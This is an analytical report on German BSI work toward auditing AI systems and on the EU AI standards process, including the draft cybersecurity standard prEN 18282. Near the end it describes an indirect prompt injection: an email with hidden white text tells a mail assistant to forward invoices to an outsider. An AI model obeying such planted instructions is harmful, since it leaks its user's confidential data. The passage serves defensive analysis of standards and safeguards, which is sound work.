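Each application was first scored separately, and the summary shows the highest score in each cell. Suppose one system has a 9 for traceability and a 2 for security, while another has a 3 and a 6. The summary would show a 9 and a 6, although neither system reaches both. The talks were different enough for this to matter. One presented a lane-keeping system whose control network has only 19 neurons, so researchers could identify the role of each. Another covered how service providers manage AI development, which mainly concerns traceability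 and risk management.

Taking the maximum is defensible for the authors' stated purpose of showing what was already possible in principle. It is less suitable for their other aim, tracking progress, because an additional talk can raise a maximum but never lower it. A matrix based on 20 talks would therefore tend to look better than one based on ten even if audit methods had not improved. A fair comparison over time would have to use the same applications each year. Readers also cannot check how the summary was derived, because the authors withheld the matrices for individual talks to avoid misunderstandings.

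Berghoff and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the scores rough estimates meant to illustrate the method, write that "their informative value should not be overrated", and state that the matrix is not a certification scheme. The matrix's broad ranking of the seven aspects is more credible than any single score, since it agrees with the 2021 white paper and with the published failures of defences. But many of the same people wrote both papers, so the white paper is not independent confirmation.

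The authors limited the matrix to technical requirements for security and safety that can be assessed objectively. It leaves out bias, data privacy and human oversight, although the draft AI Act covered all three. The authors regarded these as ethical questions centred on users, and wanted others to deal with them.

This division is hard to defend for bias. An auditor can measure whether a system makes more errors for one group than for another, much as one measures accuracy, and the first white paper had used such a difference as a warning. One of the ten talks described how an audit of a skin cancer app identified problems with biased data. The BSI's limited remit may partly explain the division, since von Twickel listed ethics among the "non-BSI-relevant" aspects in his 2023 slides. The authors did note that others could easily add columns for bias and privacy.

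### The later workshops

The 2022 white paper promised a systematic list of scoring rules within a year, followed by an updated matrix. Neither seems to have appeared. In June 2023, 13 months after the paper was published, von Twickel still presented its original matrix. He added two dimensions, the conditions of each use and the progress of research, to be studied by comparing several matrices. Such comparisons would have made common scoring rules even more necessary.

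A third workshop, planned for 24 November 2022, was to build on the matrix and focus on explainable AI in medicine, according to the Hochschulforum Digitalisierung's *AI Forum 2022* (2022). Von Twickel's slides include an invitation to another in November 2023, on the challenges of generative AI. The BSI lists only the white papers of 2021 and 2022 as results of the series. The organisers have apparently not published conclusions from the later meetings or a second set of scores to compare with the first.

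### Auditability in 2025 and 2026

Other assessments suggest that the overall situation changed slowly. In its written answers for the German parliament, *Fragenkatalog zur Öffentlichen Anhörung des Ausschusses für Digitales am 24.05.2023* (2023), BSI stated that AI systems should provably meet requirements suited to their use, but that some of what was needed to prove this was still missing. Two years later, Meyer-Vitali (2025) wrote in *AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung* that experts still had to define many aspects of the AI Act before careful testing could take place.

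The most detailed recent account comes from TÜV AUSTRIA, which has been developing its own audit catalogue since 2019 and has used it on systems in operation. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) reported that there was still no detailed scheme for assessing conformity with the AI Act. Existing accredited schemes focused on management practices or single aspects of performance, partly because the technical questions were still being researched. The 2022 matrix shows a similar pattern. Thomas Doms, who co-wrote the paper, had also co-written both white papers.

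Their own method is statistical. The developer defines where and how the system will operate, in enough detail for an outsider to draw a fair sample of inputs. The developer then sets minimum performance requirements according to the risks, and a test on independent data has to show that the system meets them.

The choice of sample can change the result considerably. In the paper's example, a system looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If inspectors draw parts at random, the system can reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If they draw equal numbers of each colour, it needs at least 60% accuracy on red parts to reach 80% overall.

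The test also has to allow for chance. In the BSI's trial audit, the threshold was 90% accuracy on 2,580 pictures. A network that got exactly 90% right might have a true accuracy slightly below that. An auditor would need to see about 91%, or roughly 2,350 correct answers, to conclude with the usual 5% risk of error that the true accuracy exceeds 90%, provided the pictures are independent of each other.

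Schweighofer and colleagues list mistakes they have met in audits, several of which bear on the BSI's trial. Developers put pictures from one video sequence into both the training and the test data, simulate operating conditions with filters instead of collecting real pictures, and trust a model too much because an explanation method, such as a heat map, points to the centre of an object. The trial relied on simulated rain and heat maps, so it would need stronger evidence to meet this later standard.

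*A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, discusses weaknesses in explanation methods that attackers could exploit. Progress in this column of the matrix may therefore be smaller than the number of available tools suggests. Two of the paper's four authors work at TÜV Informationstechnik, which took part in the BSI's trial.

Because random samples rarely include attacks, the TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue also requires developers to consider possible attacks and defences, and to test the model with current attack methods. If they add a defence, they must assess how much it improves robustness. Data poisoning remained a subject for future work. According to the paper, TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate is not part of an accredited scheme and does not replace the assessment that the AI Act requires.

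Customers can nevertheless already ask for audits. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) sets out public test requirements based on the AI Act and on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for the management of AI. The first checks are whether the product is an AI system and whether the law prohibits its use. These checks are useful, but they do not measure how well a network withstands an attack.

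The BSI has continued along the path set out in 2021, from individual uses to general criteria. It has published a catalogue of almost 100 test criteria for AI in finance, developed from real uses in that sector, according to the consultancy d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*. Each criterion comes with suitable test methods and possible tools, and the catalogue includes fairness, which the 2022 matrix left out. d-fine suggests that other sectors could use the catalogue as a guide. The catalogue is close to the modular toolbox in the plan's fourth step, and the BSI's A5 draft of July 2026 extends the effort to AI systems in general.

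## European standards and BSI guidance on language models

The BSI has little control over the last step in its plan, the move from technical guidelines to standards. The EU AI standards with the most legal weight are harmonised standards, which private European organisations write at the European Commission's request. They are meant to set out in practical terms what the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires.

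### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. Both bodies are made up of national standards organisations, and working groups in their joint AI committee, JTC 21, draft the standards.

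A finished draft goes to public enquiry. Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the member countries have 12 weeks to vote and comment, and that 17 partner and liaison organisations can also comment. The working group then revises the draft, and the members take a formal vote. If they approve the text, CEN and CENELEC publish it as a European standard. The standard has no special effect under the AI Act until the Commission assesses it and cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

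Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle, but gives no figures. Under Article 40, a system that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may prove compliance in some other way. But because "appropriate" is so vague, most companies will probably prefer the standard, so the people who write it will largely decide what Article 15 requires in practice.

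EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems, was the first standard to complete the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers how a company organises its work. Resistance to attacks, which the 2022 matrix rated as much harder to audit, does not yet have a standard.

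### When the rules apply, and to whom

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, and its preamble lists the late standards as one reason. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of these requirements would have taken effect.

The new date is 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, it is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

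The Act's high-risk requirements apply only indirectly to cars, the subject of most of von Twickel's tests. Regulators must take the requirements into account when they write new rules for vehicle approval. A harmonised standard may influence those rules, but following it would not be enough to get a vehicle approved. The 2026 amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that only assist the user. A manufacturer could argue that this exclusion covers the traffic sign assistant in the BSI's trial audit, which only displays signs to the driver.

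The amendment moves machinery into the same indirect regime, but until separate standards for AI in machines are available, a machine's high-risk AI system can be presumed to conform if it follows the AI Act's standards. Von Twickel's division is also responsible for Industry 4.0, the networking of factories and their machines, so the standards may affect that part of his field sooner than they affect cars.

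### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

The standard closest to von Twickel's subject is the draft prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. JTC 21's Working Group 5, convened by Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, is responsible for it. The project began on 5 November 2024, according to DIN, the German standards institute.

The text reproduced in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* is for high-risk systems, though others can use it. A provider first describes the system's circumstances and the assets that need protection, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats and works out which risks matter. The provider then chooses measures against those risks, tests the system and documents the results.

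For each main type of attack, the draft has requirements under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. In a traffic sign system, for example, a developer might train the network on altered signs to prevent errors and compare its output with a digital map to detect them. The car could respond to a mismatch by warning the driver, and the developer could resolve the weakness by retraining the network. Control means limiting the damage, perhaps by never letting the car speed up based on the network's output alone.

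| Attack or weakness in prEN 18282 | What it involves | Treatment in the 2020 review |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulated training data, or manipulated data that a system retrieves during use | One of the two main attacks, though only for training data |
| Model poisoning | Manipulated parameters, training processes or ready-made components | Covered among the threats in training and from suppliers |
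| Adversarial examples and model evasion | Inputs that make a trained model fail | The other main attack |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extraction of training data, the model or its hidden instructions | Mentioned, but outside its scope |
| Model flaws | Weaknesses in design, configuration or implementation | Partly covered, for instance flaws in ready-made networks |
| Prompt injection | Instructions smuggled into the input of a language model or similar system | Not covered |

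The overlap is considerable, but it does not prove that the review influenced the draft. Article 15(5) of the AI Act lists the first five items, and the draft's scope repeats the article's wording almost exactly, so the working group had to cover them whether or not any of its members had read the review. The draft cites a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 27090, for its definitions of data poisoning and model theft. Von Twickel and his co-authors had taken the attacks from published research that was also available to lawmakers and standards writers.

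The 2020 review recommended ordinary IT security, organisational measures and defences inside the model as parts of a single system. The draft standard, prEN 18282, leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards and puts most organisational controls in an annex of recommendations. This avoids duplication, but a company that followed only the draft would build only some of the layers that the review described as necessary.

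The draft also covers only attacks, so it would apply to just one of the two failures in the BSI's trial audit. The network's poor result against deliberately altered images is a cybersecurity problem, but its poor result in simulated rain is a matter of robustness under Article 15, for which a provider would need a different standard.

### What counts as secure enough

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but its clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page. A page is hardly enough to set thresholds for systems as different as a face recognition gate and a credit scoring program, so providers will probably have to set and justify their own. The BSI's project team also had to choose its own threshold in the trial audit.

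If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can also use another one and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible while defences are still immature, since a rigid list would soon be out of date. However, much then depends on whether the person who checks the justification understands the attack. The draft states that no measure can eliminate every risk, which is consistent with the 2020 review's doubts about formal certification.

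The testing requirements are closer to what the BSI's researchers had asked for. A provider has to identify the relevant adversarial attacks, design and run tests, and state what it assumes an attacker knows. That assumption matters because some attackers adapt their methods to the defences they face. Other clauses cover poisoning tests and red-team tests, in which specialists act as attackers.

The draft's definition of an adversarial example requires a "small perturbation", a phrase that describes slight changes to pixels better than it describes a sticker on a road sign. The draft defines model evasion more broadly, to cover any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A tester who used only the narrower definition could miss the physical attacks that the BSI's project team considered the greater threat.

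### The status of prEN 18282

CEN submitted the draft to public enquiry on 7 May 2026. The enquiry closed on 6 July, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (ISS, 2026). It lasted about two months, compared with 12 weeks for the quality management standard. DIN (2026) gave the German public until 15 July. The Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* (2026) lists the closure of the enquiry and a formal vote as the next steps.

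The catalogues still list prEN 18282 as a draft. In June, iTeh Standards gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, but companies would gain the presumption of conformity only once the standard is cited in the Official Journal. EN 18286 was cited there 265 days after its enquiry ended on 22 January 2026. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be cited in late March 2027, about eight months before the first high-risk requirements apply. This forecast is weak because it rests on one precedent, and a technical text on attacks may well attract more objections than one on management.

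The Commission considers the system too slow. In October 2026 it proposed changes meant to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications", technical rules for cases where no standard is ready. Companies could also use interim results to help show conformity. Faster work would suit a field where attacks change quickly, but it would leave less time to check whether a test measures what it should.

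### Von Twickel's documented part

The evidence for von Twickel's own link to standardisation is his 2023 talk, in which he listed CEN-CENELEC among the international bodies in which the BSI takes part, along with ISO, the telecommunications standards institute ETSI and an ENISA working group. His national list included work on a German roadmap for AI standards. The memberships belong to the agency, and his slides list no personal role for him in any of them.

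Von Twickel described how his division's work could reach the standards bodies. The BSI would first write documents for individual fields, then develop general technical guidelines, and use both to contribute to standards and regulation. For the AIMobilityAudit project, he set the goal of using the results as a "blueprint for standardization activities". These were the BSI's intentions, and they don't show whether any result entered a particular standard. The project for prEN 18282 began 17 months after the talk.

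Outsiders would struggle to trace such a contribution. An NGO complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish who sits on JTC 21 and whose interests they represent. Meeting minutes are not public either. The NGO argued that large technology companies dominate the work.

JTC 21 has responded through its Task Group Inclusiveness, which is concerned with wider participation. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) announced the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen and promised a report on it. A newsletter helps people who want to follow or join the work, but it does not answer the complaint about names, because readers still cannot tell who proposed or opposed a requirement.

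The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more, but she suggested ways it could press the standards bodies to be more open. Her inquiry concerned the Commission, so the finding does not clear CEN and CENELEC of the criticism. There may be good reasons to protect individual experts from pressure, but publishing only their employers' names would still reveal much about whose interests are represented.

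### A5 and the modular catalogue

The BSI can write its own criteria without waiting for JTC 21. Its draft framework A5 (AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture) is for providers and operators of AI systems and people responsible for developing or overseeing them. According to usd, the criteria published in July 2026 form a baseline module that does not depend on a particular technology or use.

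The audit method follows C5, the BSI's criteria for secure cloud services, and ISAE 3000, an international standard for non-financial audits. An independent auditor examines whether an organisation's controls meet the criteria and writes a report for customers. The approach is familiar to auditing firms and works across many industries.

The BSI had already added AI criteria to C5 in an earlier catalogue, the *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4). For example, one C5 criterion requires the provider to manage risks systematically, and AIC4 builds on this criterion by requiring the provider to consider attacks specific to AI. A customer usually needs both the C5 audit report, which covers ordinary IT security, and the AIC4 report, which covers the AI.

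In 2023 von Twickel called for a modular catalogue of requirements with instructions and examples for adapting it to any use. A5 similarly has a common base to which the BSI can add modules. The BSI also worked in an order similar to the one he planned, publishing criteria for finance and public administration in 2025, before the general draft. usd attributes A5 to the BSI as a whole, so these similarities are not evidence that he designed it.

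Beyond a catalogue, his list of open tasks included measurable indicators of trustworthiness and shared data, scenario databases and simulations, so that different auditors could compare their results. A baseline for every technology can require developers to test for attacks, but it can hardly specify the right attacks for each kind of model. Without common test material, two auditors could apply the same A5 criterion to similar traffic sign systems and accept very different levels of robustness. More specific modules could reduce this problem.

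### Guidance on language models

Von Twickel's slides showed large language models among several fields needing their own guidance. The BSI had issued its first report on them in May 2023, a month before his talk. It later revised the report and expanded it to cover generative AI, which includes programs that produce images and video. The English version does not list von Twickel as an author, but his slides cited the report's main recommendation, a systematic risk analysis for each specific use.

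Many of the risks in the report arise without any attacker. A language model can state falsehoods fluently, produce insecure code or repeat parts of its training data. Users may trust the model too readily, and whatever they type may reach the company that runs it. Criminals can misuse a model to write phishing messages, disinformation or malware. Attackers can also target the model itself by poisoning its data, extracting confidential information or manipulating its input.

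The case for analysing each use separately is that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. If it drafts advertising slogans that an employee reads before publication, a false statement is a nuisance. If it can read a company's email and send replies, an outsider may be able to make it disclose secrets. But the recommendation leaves the hardest judgement to organisations that may know little about AI. The BSI has since offered public administration more concrete help with a separate set of criteria for generative AI, in German, which usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* describes.

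The email example involves indirect prompt injection, which prEN 18282 defines as hiding instructions in data that an AI system later processes. An attacker might send an email with white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward the latest invoices to a certain address. The mailbox owner sees nothing unusual, but the assistant receives the email and the owner's request as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. The attack requires far less expertise than the ones on traffic signs because the attacker doesn't need to alter an image or calculate gradients.

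The draft standard covers threats to generative models in a single clause of about a page, without the five headings it uses for the other attacks. The BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, have given more detailed advice. In their joint 2024 recommendations on AI programming assistants, the agencies warn about leaks of confidential code, insecure suggestions and malicious software packages, including packages that an attacker creates under a name the assistant has invented. They advise companies to analyse the risks before introducing such tools and to have experienced developers check the generated code. If the tools make programmers faster, the teams that check security have to grow too.

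In 2025 the two agencies followed this with design principles for systems built on language models, including systems in which several AI agents work together. The principles apply "zero trust", an IT security approach in which no user or component is trusted merely because it is inside the system. A language model should have only the access rights it needs for the task, and sensitive actions should require human approval. Developers should also filter inputs and outputs, isolate components, monitor the system and train its users. Both joint publications came after von Twickel's talk, so his slides cannot be used to link him to them.

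The advice rests on the same reasoning as the 2020 review, that other parts of the system have to limit what a manipulated model can do. An assistant that cannot send email cannot forward the invoices, whatever the hidden text says. Auditors can check such limits more easily than the model's behaviour, because conventional software enforces access rights. But the limits also make the tool less useful, and a person who has to approve hundreds of actions a day may soon approve them without reading them.
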